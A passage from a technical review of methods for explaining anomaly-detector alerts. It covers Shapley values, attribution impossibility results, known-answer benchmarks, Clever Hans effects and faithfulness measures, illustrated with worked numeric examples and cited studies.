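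A different v removes the healthy sensor's share. In *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) divide a score twice the one used here and replace absent readings with their averages. They prove that a variable's share is then its distance from its average times a weighted sum of all the variables' distances. A sensor that reads exactly its average therefore has a share of zero, and in the example the faulty sensor gets the whole 23.7.

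But the same property hides a sensor stuck at its average. Suppose the true value is 2, and the first sensor reads it correctly while the second is stuck at 0. The second sensor is faulty in both columns below, and each cell gives the first sensor's number, then the second's.

| Method | Second sensor reads too high: (0, 3) | Second sensor is stuck: (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading scored alone | 0 and 4.5 | 2 and 0 |
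| Shapley values with the v of Blum and colleagues | 9.6 and 14.1 | 6.3 and 4.3 |
| Shapley values with absent readings set to the average | 0 and 23.7 | 10.5 and 0 |

All three methods rank the healthy sensor first in the last column. A better formula wouldn't solve this, because a normal machine with a faulty first sensor could produce the same two readings. An engineer would need a third sensor, or some knowledge of how these sensors fail.

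Causal methods are meant to supply such knowledge. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) models each variable as a function of its causes plus its own random noise, then divides the outlier score among the noise terms. A variable with unusual noise is a likely root cause, unlike one that only passed on a disturbance from another variable. The method depends on having the right causal model, and even then a fault can be hard to find. In simulations, *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) found that its method performed poorly when the disturbance was smaller than the ordinary noise.

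Researchers also disagree about whether marginal or conditional SHAP suits correlated features better, though neither version was designed to find a broken sensor. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application.

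### Limits that apply to attributions in general

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing.

Suppose a model scores payments on amount alone, and gives a $1,000 payment 60 and the reference payment of $0 a score of 10. Attributions must add up to the difference, so the amount gets 50. But the score might still be rising at $1,000, flat from $800 onward, or falling after a peak at $900. The attribution is 50 in all three cases, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether a slightly smaller payment would score lower.

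The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are additive and also *linear*, which means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem assumes that some reference values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model can take enough different shapes outside that range. Then, for any two ways the model might behave near the case, there are models that behave in those ways and have the same attribution for the feature, so a test based only on the attribution can't distinguish them.

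This is a worst-case result across all the models allowed, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on a particular detector. It doesn't apply to linear models. Tree ensembles don't strictly meet the assumptions either, because their outputs change in steps, but the payment example works for them too.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at showing whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did better on images. The networks were ordinary predictive models, not anomaly detectors, so the problem could be larger or smaller for alerts.

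One response is to give up additivity. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They keep a form of linearity and build attributions from very simple models that each output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. This method falls outside the theorem's assumptions, but averaging over the other features can still hide what the model does near a particular alert.

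Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to choose a specific question and then query the model repeatedly to answer it. A bank that wants to know whether a smaller payment would have passed can score the same payment at $900, $800 and so on. The same approach made it easy to confirm that the 1900 birth date caused the alert on the sofa order, since changing the date removed the alert.

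Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across retrained models. Their result concerns the importance of features across a whole dataset, so it applies only indirectly to single alerts. But it means that if the usual top reason changes after a bank retrains its model, the change is not necessarily an explainer's error.

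Huang and Marques-Silva make a different objection to Shapley values in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal rule, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output but would not if any value were removed. They prove that, for some models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. How often this happens in real detectors is an open question. Shapley values measure average changes from a reference and were never meant to identify minimal rules, but an analyst who reads "top reasons for this alert" is unlikely to have average changes in mind.

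An invented fraud score shows how much SHAP's attributions can differ from the reason for a score. Any payment from a foreign IP address scores 60. A payment from a domestic address scores 80 if the account is new and 0 if it is old. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 50. For a payment from a foreign address and a new account, SHAP attributes 10 to the account's age and 0 to the foreign address. Yet the foreign address alone guarantees the score of 60, whatever the account's age.

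If the bank raises an alert at any score above 50, a new account is also enough to guarantee one, because it scores either 60 or 80. The account's age is then relevant to the alert, though not to the exact score. The foreign address is relevant to both, but SHAP still gives it 0.

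## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

The proofs about attributions do not show how well explainers perform on a working detector. Researchers measure this with *known-answer tests*, in which they decide which features an explainer should name before running it, then compare the features it names with that list.

### Two kinds of answer key

A *data-based key* lists the abnormal features of the case, which either an expert marked or the researchers made abnormal themselves. A *model-based key* lists the features that the model has been shown to use, for example because changing them changes its output.

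In the thief's sofa order, an investigator would mark the delivery address, but the detector's score came almost entirely from the missing date of birth. An explanation that lists the address passes a test that uses the investigator's answer key and fails one that uses the model-based key. The results are reversed for an explanation that lists the missing date of birth.

When an explanation doesn't match a data-based key, the explainer may have misdescribed the model, the model may have relied on something the expert didn't mark, or the expert may have missed a feature that really is abnormal. The test score doesn't show which of these happened. A mismatch with a model-based key is stronger evidence against the explainer, because the key reflects what the model uses, even where the model has learned something wrong. But whoever makes the key has to define what counts as using a feature, and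 an explainer built on a different definition can fail for that reason alone.

The German AI research centre DFKI notes that human-annotated answer keys usually test whether an explanation is plausible, because they record what people expect and not how the model decides. Treating the result as a measure of faithfulness means assuming that a model with accurate predictions reaches them for the intended reasons.

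### 86 frauds in a simulated company

Tritscher and colleagues tested explainers on accounting fraud. Their data came from a business game that simulates a production company inside real company software, with several kinds of financial fraud staged during play. Auditing experts marked the features of each fraudulent record that pointed to the fraud. Tritscher and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal records, then explained its scores for 86 fraud cases from another run of the game.

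Each explanation received a ROC score. For a single case, this is the percentage chance that a feature the auditors marked ranks above one they didn't. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one should average 50.

| Reference values | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the normal data | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Zeros | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| Nearest normal record | 56.0 | 54.9 |
| Optimised for each case | 88.6 | 90.8 |

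The detector and the fraud cases are the same in every row, so the gap of almost 33 points between SHAP's best and worst results comes entirely from the reference values. An analyst could get a good list or a nearly useless one, depending on a setting that the screen probably doesn't show.

The optimised values come from Takeishi and Kawahara's rule, which searches near the alert for values that the detector scores as normal. One reason to expect this rule to agree with auditors is that its penalty for moving away from the alert tends to leave harmless features close to their own values, so they get little credit. The nearest normal record may do badly because it can share the alert's suspicious value. Replacing that value with itself changes nothing, so the feature gets no credit.

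LIME scored 75.7, about the same as SHAP with average values, but its scores varied much less between cases, with a standard deviation of 3.9 compared with 17.1 for SHAP. A simpler method multiplies the slope of the model's score in each feature by the feature's value. It scored 88.1 without any search, almost as high as SHAP with optimised values.

These scores measure agreement with auditors, so they don't show that the optimised values gave the most faithful explanations. If the autoencoder relied on a field that the auditors ignored, a faithful explainer would have scored lower for naming it. To reduce this risk, Tritscher and colleagues chose a strong detector. They rejected the best performer, a one-class support vector machine, because its decisions were erratic. This makes it less likely that the detector caused the mismatches, but doesn't rule it out.

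The random baseline was also far lower than expected. Explanations made of random numbers scored 22.7 instead of 50, so the scores are more reliable for identifying the best explainer than for measuring how far each one was above chance.

SHAP's explanations of network intrusion detectors also depend on the reference values. They can be high-quality, but the default settings don't work reliably across detectors, and values that suit one detector may not suit another.

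### Why the same methods struggled with wire mesh

Tritscher and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of wire mesh, using 264 normal images for training and 57 faulty ones for testing. Human annotators had marked the pixels of each fault. The detector used two neural networks. One had learned to imitate the other on normal images only, so a large difference between their outputs indicated a fault.

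LIME scored 56.6 and SHAP between 57.7 and 67.8, depending on the reference values, while random numbers scored 50.2. The cause was again what the explainers put in place of the features they removed. If SHAP replaces a bent wire with the average of the training images, it creates a blurred patch that no normal mesh contains. The anomaly score can then stay high even though the fault is gone, so the faulty pixels get too little credit. If the patch comes from the most similar normal photograph instead, its wires don't line up with the wires around it.

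The optimised values failed in a more surprising way. The search often returned a photograph that the detector classified as normal even though it looked identical to the original, with the wire still bent. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*. It results from an error in the detector and doesn't show undamaged mesh.

Yet integrated gradients scored 96.2 on the same images with optimised reference values. The invisible changes were close to the bent wires, so the method highlighted the right places. It may have done better than SHAP because it uses only one complete reference image, whereas SHAP fills in the missing parts of many incomplete ones.

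Tritscher and colleagues think it is unclear how to interpret these explanations. The explanations are accurate about the detector, which does score the altered photograph as normal. But a factory engineer would naturally, and wrongly, assume that the comparison was with an intact mesh.

### One faulty gate

Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, made their answer key without expert judgement. They took four digital circuits with between 5 and 14 inputs and listed the outputs for every combination of inputs. They then made four faulty versions of each circuit by replacing one logic gate with its opposite, such as a NAND gate with an AND gate, and listed the outputs again. Any row with a changed output was an anomaly.

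An algorithm produces the key by working backwards from a wrong output. At each gate, it finds the smallest sets of incoming signals that would change the gate's output if reversed, and follows those signals back until it reaches the circuit's inputs. In one example from the smallest circuit, all the relevant inputs are 0 and the output is 1 when it should be 0. Two signals enter the last gate, but only one could change the output by itself. That signal depends on input 5, so the key for this row is input 5 alone.

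The table gives each explainer's precision. If the key has three inputs, for example, precision is the share of the explainer's top three inputs that are in the key.

| Number of inputs in the circuit | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 9 (carry circuit) | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 9 (adder) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

KernelSHAP usually ranked a correct input first, but on the three larger circuits wrong inputs took about a third of the top places. When Antwarg Friedman and colleagues added up to six irrelevant inputs, KernelSHAP's results stayed fairly stable, while LIME's became much worse on the two nine-input circuits. LIME may do worse because it draws its altered values from a normal distribution, although a circuit's inputs can only be 0 or 1.

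The scores are probably somewhat too high for all the explainers, because Antwarg Friedman and colleagues tried several background sizes for each circuit and kept the one that scored best against the answer key. An auditor with a real alert has no answer key, so cannot tune the explainer this way.

The key is exact, but it is still data-based because it describes the faulty circuit rather than the detector. The detector, a simplified stand-in for an autoencoder, rebuilds each row with the healthy circuit's outputs. In the example above, the healthy circuit's output depends on inputs 2 and 5, because reversing either would change it. An explainer could therefore rank input 2 first, correctly describing how the detector arrives at the expected output, and still get no credit.

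### Finding the broken disk

Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*. They ran a cluster of servers with software from the storage company Scality and broke parts of it on purpose by disconnecting disks, cutting servers off from the network or stopping programs. The benchmark has 215 recordings, some without failures. Each recording covers 18 hours and has 171 measurements per minute. The answer key marks the measurements that belong to the components they broke.

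One study compared 18 detectors and selected three of the best, each of a different design. For each detector, it ranked the 171 measurements by the scores the detector gave them. The rankings were nearly indistinguishable from random, even though the detectors were good at detecting that something had gone wrong.

This test ranked individual measurements by their errors, without using SHAP or any other post-hoc explainer. Detectors that rebuild or forecast the data usually compute their scores directly from these errors, so the ranking is about as close to the score as an explanation can get. It still didn't identify the broken disk, and a more faithful explainer wouldn't necessarily do better.

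Part of the mismatch may come from the answer key, which lists only the components that Stanzione and colleagues attacked directly. When a server drops out, the rest of the cluster also behaves abnormally. A detector that reacts to the extra load elsewhere has found a real abnormality, but this is scored as a mistake because the affected components aren't in the key.

The rankings' scores also depend on how many measurements are marked. The rankings did worst on disk failures and best on simultaneous crashes of several storage programs. A single disk failure affects 4 of the 171 measurements on average, while the simultaneous crashes affect about 140. A measurement picked at random would therefore be correct about 2% of the time for a disk failure and 82% for the crashes, so the better results may not mean the explanations were better.

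Stanzione and colleagues also gave the recordings to five large language models, in three formats, and asked them to name at least one affected measurement. Average accuracy was 1% to 2%.

### When the model supplies the key

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built model-based answer keys. In their simplest test, they trained a neural network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each case, they lowered one feature by a single step and recorded how much the network's output changed. The altered case was still ordinary for this network, so the key didn't depend on inputs unlike its training data.

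They then measured how closely the way each explainer divided importance among the features matched the key, where 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, scored 0.98. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

The answer key records the effect of a tiny change in each feature, which is nearly the definition of a slope, whereas KernelSHAP compared each feature with a reference value of 0. For the $1,000 payment whose score is flat from $800 onward, a key of this kind gives the amount no importance, while SHAP with a reference of $0 attributes the whole rise in score to it. Both are right, so SHAP's poor match with the key doesn't by itself show that its explanations are wrong. Someone who wants to know why the payment scored higher than a $0 payment needs SHAP's answer.

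The results of their image test are harder to excuse in this way. The test uses cartoon birds, and the key records how the output changes when a whole part, such as the beak, is removed. The network's training images included birds with missing parts, so these images weren't unfamiliar either. All six explainers scored between 0.29 and 0.38. However, the key gives every pixel in a part the same importance, so an explainer that highlights only the edge of a wing loses points even if the network relies mainly on the edge.

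In a third test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted the birds' outlines into time series. The best explainer, which hides random stretches of the series, scored 0.52. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, possibly because it treated up to 1,251 points as separate features and had only a small background dataset. The model often misidentified the bird, which would have made an answer key based on the data very hard to interpret. These errors don't matter when the key is based on the model, because even a wrong prediction has features that produced it.

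These models were classifiers, so the figures don't carry over directly to anomaly detectors.

### Right case, wrong reason

When a detector flags the right case for a spurious reason, researchers call it the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's gestures.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three types of image detector: a density model, an autoencoder and a deep one-class network. The one-class network learns to place normal images close to a central point and scores new images by their distance from it. The researchers tested the detectors on altered handwritten digits and on photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, all with known faults.

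To find out which pixels a detector relied on, they used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the detector's score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. They then measured the detector's accuracy and how well the explanation matched the marked fault, both on a scale up to 100, and subtracted the match from the accuracy. A large difference suggests that the detector finds faulty products by relying on the wrong pixels.

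The largest difference between detection accuracy and explanation match was 76.0, for toothbrushes. The one-class network detected faulty ones with an accuracy of 96.4, but its explanations scored only about 20 for matching the marked faults. On an open zipper, it responded more to the border between the fabric and the white background than to the opening itself. Another bottle image showed a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder flagged it mainly because of fine details near the edge. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) reports that another image detector also flagged some images for incorrect reasons, according to LIME.

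If these explanations are correct, a perfectly faithful explainer would score very badly against the marked faults, while an unfaithful one that highlighted anything odd in the picture would score well. Good detection is therefore not enough to justify the assumption behind data-based keys.

But the difference counts as a Clever Hans effect only if the explainer is faithful, and it may not be. For autoencoders, layer-wise relevance propagation uses a simplified treatment of the reconstruction error. Tritscher and colleagues found that this simplification reduced the method's ROC score on the accounting frauds from 88.0 to 65.3.

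The subtraction also exaggerates the effect. Kauffmann and colleagues measured the match with cosine similarity, which compares the whole pattern of importance with the marked area and can be low even when the ranking is good. On the wire mesh, the explanations with a nearly perfect ROC score of 96.2 had a cosine similarity of 34.5, so an accurate detector with explanations that good would still show a difference of about 60.

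Kauffmann and colleagues show mathematically, without relying on an explainer, that when a case has very many features, such as pixels, a density model's score is approximately the squared distance between that case and the average normal case. Harmless variation adds to this distance just as a fault does. In photographs of wood, the grain contributed far more to the score than the small holes that made the wood defective.

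Whether the grain is a "wrong reason" depends on the comparison. In an invented example, the grain of every board adds 10 to the score, a hole adds 5, and the factory raises an alert above 12. A board with a hole scores 15. An explanation that divides the full score attributes two thirds of it to the grain, but one that compares the board with a normal board attributes the whole difference of 5 to the hole. The alert depends on both, since neither would exceed 12 alone. If a new camera smoothed out some of the grain, so that it added only 4, the board with the hole would score 9 and pass inspection.

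The inspection model in the 2024 study by Kauffmann and colleagues failed this way. It scored a product by its distance from the most similar normal photographs. After the switch to cleaner resizing, it missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The smoother images lowered all the products' scores, so a new threshold might have caught some of the missed defects. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got noticeably worse.

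This experiment is better evidence of a Clever Hans effect than a mismatch with expert marks would be, because it changed the suspected feature and observed how the detector responded. Comparison with the marks might not have raised suspicion, since the pixels that contributed most to the score were mostly in the actual defects, with a smaller share in the background. The detector's reliance on fine detail became clear only when Kauffmann and colleagues divided the score by level of detail as well as by pixel.

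## Can faithfulness be measured when the true reasons are unknown?

An auditor with a real alert doesn't know which features caused it, but can still change the case and run the detector again. If an explanation is faithful, replacing the features it lists should change the score more than replacing other features would. Most measures of faithfulness use this idea, but they differ in which features they replace and what counts as a good result. These differences can change which explanation ranks highest.

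### Five measures, one payment

Let s(x) be the score of a case x, and let R be the features an explanation lists. The case "without R" replaces the listed features with reference values. The case "only R" keeps the listed features and replaces all the others with reference values.

- *Comprehensiveness* is s(x) − s(without R), the fall in the score when the listed features are gone. Higher is better.
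- *Sufficiency* is s(x) − s(only R), the fall in the score when nothing but the listed features remains. Despite the name, lower is better.
- A *deletion test* replaces the features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and averages the score over the steps. Lower is better, because the score should collapse early.
- An *insertion test* starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. Higher is better.
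- *Infidelity* checks the size of the attributions as well as their order. For yes-or-no features it is the average of (Σφᵢ − [s(x) − s(without S)])² over chosen sets S, where Σφᵢ adds up the attributions of the features in S. Lower is better. The general formula also multiplies each attribution by the size of the change to its feature.

Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depended on the listed features, and sufficiency tests whether those features were enough to produce it. For the payment whose foreign IP address and foreign phone number would each have raised the alert alone, a list with only the IP address gets a perfect result for sufficiency and the worst possible result for comprehensiveness.

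Shanklin and colleagues build a model, with four yes-or-no features, on which such measures conflict. Suppose the features record whether a payment's amount, country, device and hour are unusual. One payment is unusual in all four ways and scores 20.

| Unusual features that remain | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but amount | 8 |
| All but country | 17 |
| All but device | 18 |
| All but hour | 19 |
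| Amount and country | 1 |
| Country and device | 7 |
| Device and hour | 6 |
| Amount and hour | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

Three explanations of the payment give the features different attributions, so their top two features differ. Each column below shows one explanation's attributions, in the order amount, country, device, hour. Each set used to calculate infidelity here contains a single feature. Shanklin and colleagues report infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the deletion and insertion results follow from the same scores.

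| Measure | Amount, country (12, 3, 2, 1) | Country, device (2, 4, 3, 1) | Device, hour (2, 1, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | **6.8** | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 8.0 | **9.2** | 8.6 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on at least one measure. Replacing the amount alone lowers the score by 12 points, more than replacing any other single feature, so the explanation that puts the amount first does best when features are replaced one at a time. But an unusual amount and country score only 1 by themselves, so that pair is far from sufficient. Replacing the device and hour leaves only the unusual amount and country, so the device and hour do best on comprehensiveness. Adding an unusual feature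 never lowers the model's score, so strange behaviour in the model doesn't explain the conflict between measures.

The conflict concerns the score and may not matter for the alert. If the bank raises alerts at 10 or above, the three lists tie, because replacing any of the three pairs cancels the alert and no pair is enough to raise it alone.

### When the replacement is itself anomalous

Replacing features often creates inputs unlike the model's training data, and the model's output for these is unreliable. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Hooker and colleagues showed that this alone can make an explanation look faithful, because the model does badly on the altered inputs whichever features mattered.

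With an anomaly detector, the error in a deletion test is also likely to make explanations look worse than they are, because the detector is designed to give high scores to unfamiliar inputs. A replacement value can be typical on its own but unusual in combination with the case's other values. The anomaly score then stays high or even rises, and the test rates the explanation poorly even though it may have been right.

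In the two-thermometer example, changing only the replacement value reverses which list has the higher comprehensiveness. The thermometers read 5 and 1, and the detector's score is the square of the difference, 16. If the test replaces readings with 0, replacing the second one raises the score to 25, so a list naming the second thermometer has a comprehensiveness of −9. A list naming the first gets 15. If the test replaces readings with 5 instead, the list naming the second thermometer gets 16 and the list naming the first gets 0.

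Network traffic can't validly contain many combinations of feature values, because protocols forbid them. For example, a connection that doesn't use TCP can't carry TCP flags, and no connection's longest packet can be shorter than its average one. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, prove that explanations and their faithfulness scores can depend on how a model treats connections that break these rules. Two models that respond identically to every permitted connection may therefore get different explanations. This can't happen if the explainer and the faithfulness measure both use only permitted inputs.

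They then compared standard explainers with versions adapted to the rules, using four public datasets and three kinds of classifier. They measured *faithfulness correlation*, which compares attributions with the changes in the model's output when features are replaced. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, including all four that used a neural network. On the neural networks, the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

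That fall doesn't prove that the rule-abiding explanations were worse, because the measure replaced top-ranked features with their averages, and averages can break the same rules. The adapted LIME also drew its samples differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new sampling from the effect of the rules.

### Better replacements, and a check without any

One remedy is to let the detector supply the replacement. Elrashid and colleagues, in their study of wood-planer recordings, swapped the highlighted stretches of sound for the autoencoder's own reconstruction of them:

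> X₂ = M × X̂₁ + (1 − M) × X₁
>
> faithfulness = 1 − error(X₂) / error(X₁), or 0 if that is negative

X₁ is the original recording and X̂₁ is its reconstruction. M is 1 in the highlighted stretches and 0 elsewhere. The autoencoder then rebuilds the mixed recording X₂, and the score is the share of the original error removed. An autoencoder learns to produce normal data, so its version of a stretch should fit the sound around it. If it rebuilt the thermometer readings (5, 1) as (3, 3), replacing either reading would halve the gap between them and remove three quarters of the squared error. Both thermometers would therefore score 0.75, which is reasonable for a detector that depends equally on both.

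Elrashid and colleagues tested six explainers on a standard autoencoder and on one trained to fill in hidden patches of sound. Explanations of the patch-filling autoencoder scored higher throughout. Its error map, which shows where the reconstruction is worst, was the most faithful when the test highlighted only the top 2% to 5% of peaks. A map based on the slopes of the error best matched the intervals that experts had marked, with an F-score of 0.63.

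However, the error map had an advantage. It highlights the places where the recording and its reconstruction differ most, and the test then replaces the recording with the reconstruction in those places. An autoencoder can also reconstruct an anomaly too well, in which case the replacement is still anomalous and a correct explanation scores badly. In one version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced a stretch only if it overlapped the experts' marks, so that version partly measures localisation.

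Retraining the detector is another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) use recordings of 14 types of machine. They set one band of frequencies to zero, such as 0 to 1,600 Hz, retrain the detector on recordings without that band, and measure how its output changes. Silence in the band is then normal for the detector, because all its training recordings had it. They repeat this for each band and check whether the bands whose removal changed the output most also received the largest attributions. Occlusion, an explainer that masks small patches of the input, agreed best with these results, while gradient-based methods often failed. Occlusion and the test both blank out parts of the sound, which may explain some of occlusion's lead.

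The more basic problem is that retraining produces a different detector. Suppose a deployed fraud model relies on the IP address. Retrained without it, the model may rely on the phone number instead and score payments almost as before. The test would then rate the IP address as unimportant, although the deployed model depended on it. Retraining shows whether the data contains a substitute for a feature. This is useful to a developer, but an auditor still won't know why the deployed model raised last week's alert.

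A third check, which needs no replacement values, is to overwrite the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the explainer again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have reflected what the network had learned. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) credits such "sanity checks" to Adebayo and colleagues (2018) and groups them with retraining and infidelity as ways to test whether an explanation reflects the model. COIN would fail because it explains anomalies without using the detector. But passing proves little, because an explanation that changes completely when the weights do may still have been wrong about the trained network.

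### Explanations built into the detector

If post-hoc explanations are hard to verify, one alternative is a detector whose score is already divided among features. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) proposes one, WAND, and compares its built-in explanations with SHAP and LIME.

WAND compares cases along many directions, by default 1,024 random ones plus one for each feature. A direction is a weighted mix of features, such as 0.8 times the amount minus 0.6 times the account's age. Along each direction, WAND measures each case's distance from the median and counts only the part beyond what the most extreme normal case should reach. The directions in which a case exceeds that limit are its "witnesses", and their weighted contributions add up to its basic score.

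To calculate a feature's attribution, WAND multiplies three numbers for each witness: the witness's contribution to the score, the feature's weight in the witness's direction, and the feature's distance from its median. It then adds these products over all witnesses. This took 0.04 milliseconds and no further queries to the detector, whereas SHAP took 230 milliseconds and 9,745 queries. WAND can also compute attributions from the slopes of its score.

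Diop tested the explanations on 33 real datasets, replacing features with their medians. Diop then subtracted the deletion result from the insertion result, with each score expressed as a fraction of the case's original score. The difference runs from −1 to 1, and random explanations got about 0. In separate tests on synthetic data, Diop altered a known set of features and measured how often an altered feature ranked above an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. Some synthetic anomalies had individually extreme features, while others had values that each looked nearly normal but together broke the usual correlations.

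| Explanation | Detector explained | Real data | Synthetic, extreme values | Synthetic, broken correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND's witnesses | WAND | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| WAND's slopes | WAND | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| ECOD's built-in attribution | ECOD | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Isolation forest's built-in attribution | Isolation forest | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

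The first four rows give the fairest comparison because the methods in them explain the same detector. The better of WAND's two built-in explanations did at least as well as SHAP on 29 of the 33 datasets. However, Diop designed WAND, and the test suits it because WAND's witness attributions measure distance from the same median that the test uses to replace features. Diop tried no other replacement and acknowledges that the real-data results show only consistency with WAND's own score.

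ECOD is harder to judge. It scores each feature by how rare its value is and combines the scores, so it did very well on synthetic anomalies with extreme values. When the anomalies instead broke correlations between features, ECOD detected them barely better than chance, so its explanations of them are irrelevant. Diop concludes from the 0.29 result that real anomalies rarely consist only of single extreme values.

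The measure itself may be part of the reason. Suppose an alert scores 10 and a case with every feature at its median scores 4. Replacing every feature with its median still leaves 40% of the alert's score, so even an explanation that removes the other 60% at the first step gets only about 0.6. ECOD gives a median case a positive score because every feature adds something. WAND counts only distances beyond the normal range, so its median case should score close to 0. ECOD's attributions come directly from the terms that make up its score, so it would be odd to call them much less faithful than LIME's approximation of WAND.

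The isolation forest's result can't be explained this way, because its attributions were also at chance on the synthetic data. They count how often the trees split on each feature, with more weight for early splits. But an isolation forest picks the features for its splits at random, so the count mostly reflects those random picks. A built-in explanation can therefore be as uninformative as a bad post-hoc one, though Diop notes that more elaborate attributions for isolation forests exist and might do better.

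### Two rankings of explainers for intrusion alerts

Security teams face a similar choice of explainer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, using alerts collected over 60 days at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The network was over 99% accurate, and the researchers explained 2,000 of its decisions.

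DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between a case and a reference case back through the network, had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.42 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.18 for integrated gradients. DeepLIFT also agreed best with the five features that the university's analysts considered most important, though that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

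A second faithfulness measure is based on how the network's output changes as features are added in order of importance. DeepLIFT again ranked first, with 78%, but integrated gradients rose from last to second, with 74%. Scores also varied widely between alerts. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation of the correlation was 0.38, twice its average, so a reviewer can't assume that the average applies to a particular alert.

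El-Mahmoud and colleagues got a different order on their neural networks. With standard settings, SHAP averaged 0.63, integrated gradients 0.57 and DeepLIFT 0.51. The two studies used different data, networks and details of the measure, so neither refutes the other. But the version of SHAP that Kalakoti and colleagues used is based on DeepLIFT, and it scored 0.40 where DeepLIFT scored 0.76. Such a large gap between similar methods suggests that settings, such as the reference values, matter about as much as the choice of algorithm. Kalakoti and colleagues don't report which values their test replaced features with. A security team would do better to repeat the test on its own model than to adopt DeepLIFT because of the 0.76.

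### Agreement and stability

These measures are very sensitive to their settings, and relying on what several explainers agree on may not solve this, because explainers can agree simply because they share an assumption. With (0, 0) as the reference, SHAP and integrated gradients both give the thermometers 20 and −4. With (5, 5), they both give 0 and 16, which reverses the ranking.

The same thing happens with real data. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of model and explainer set-ups on each dataset and found an average rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.31. But the rule-abiding versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients reached 0.97 on one dataset and over 0.91 on two others. Both explained the same network and used the same rule to choose a reference case, which probably accounts for much of their agreement. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because two explainers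 with different reference cases may both be correct.

Getting the same result from repeated runs of one explainer is even weaker evidence. Standard LIME gave the same top features on every run in six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' 12 combinations. With the rule-abiding version, the average overlap between runs in those six was 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME drew its samples.

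In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models to predict missed payments, using records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The models differed only in their random seed and were almost equally accurate. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by their total SHAP values over all customers. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the rankings and is 1 if they are all identical, was 0.9775.

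The models agreed less on the features in the middle of the ranking. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, but a feature recording whether the customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The indicator for a payment eight months late in April came last every time, but only two of the 30,000 customers had that value, so no model could have made much use of it. Such easy cases raise the overall agreement without making any applicant's explanation more reliable. The rankings also cover the whole dataset, and the main reasons for one customer's refusal could vary more.

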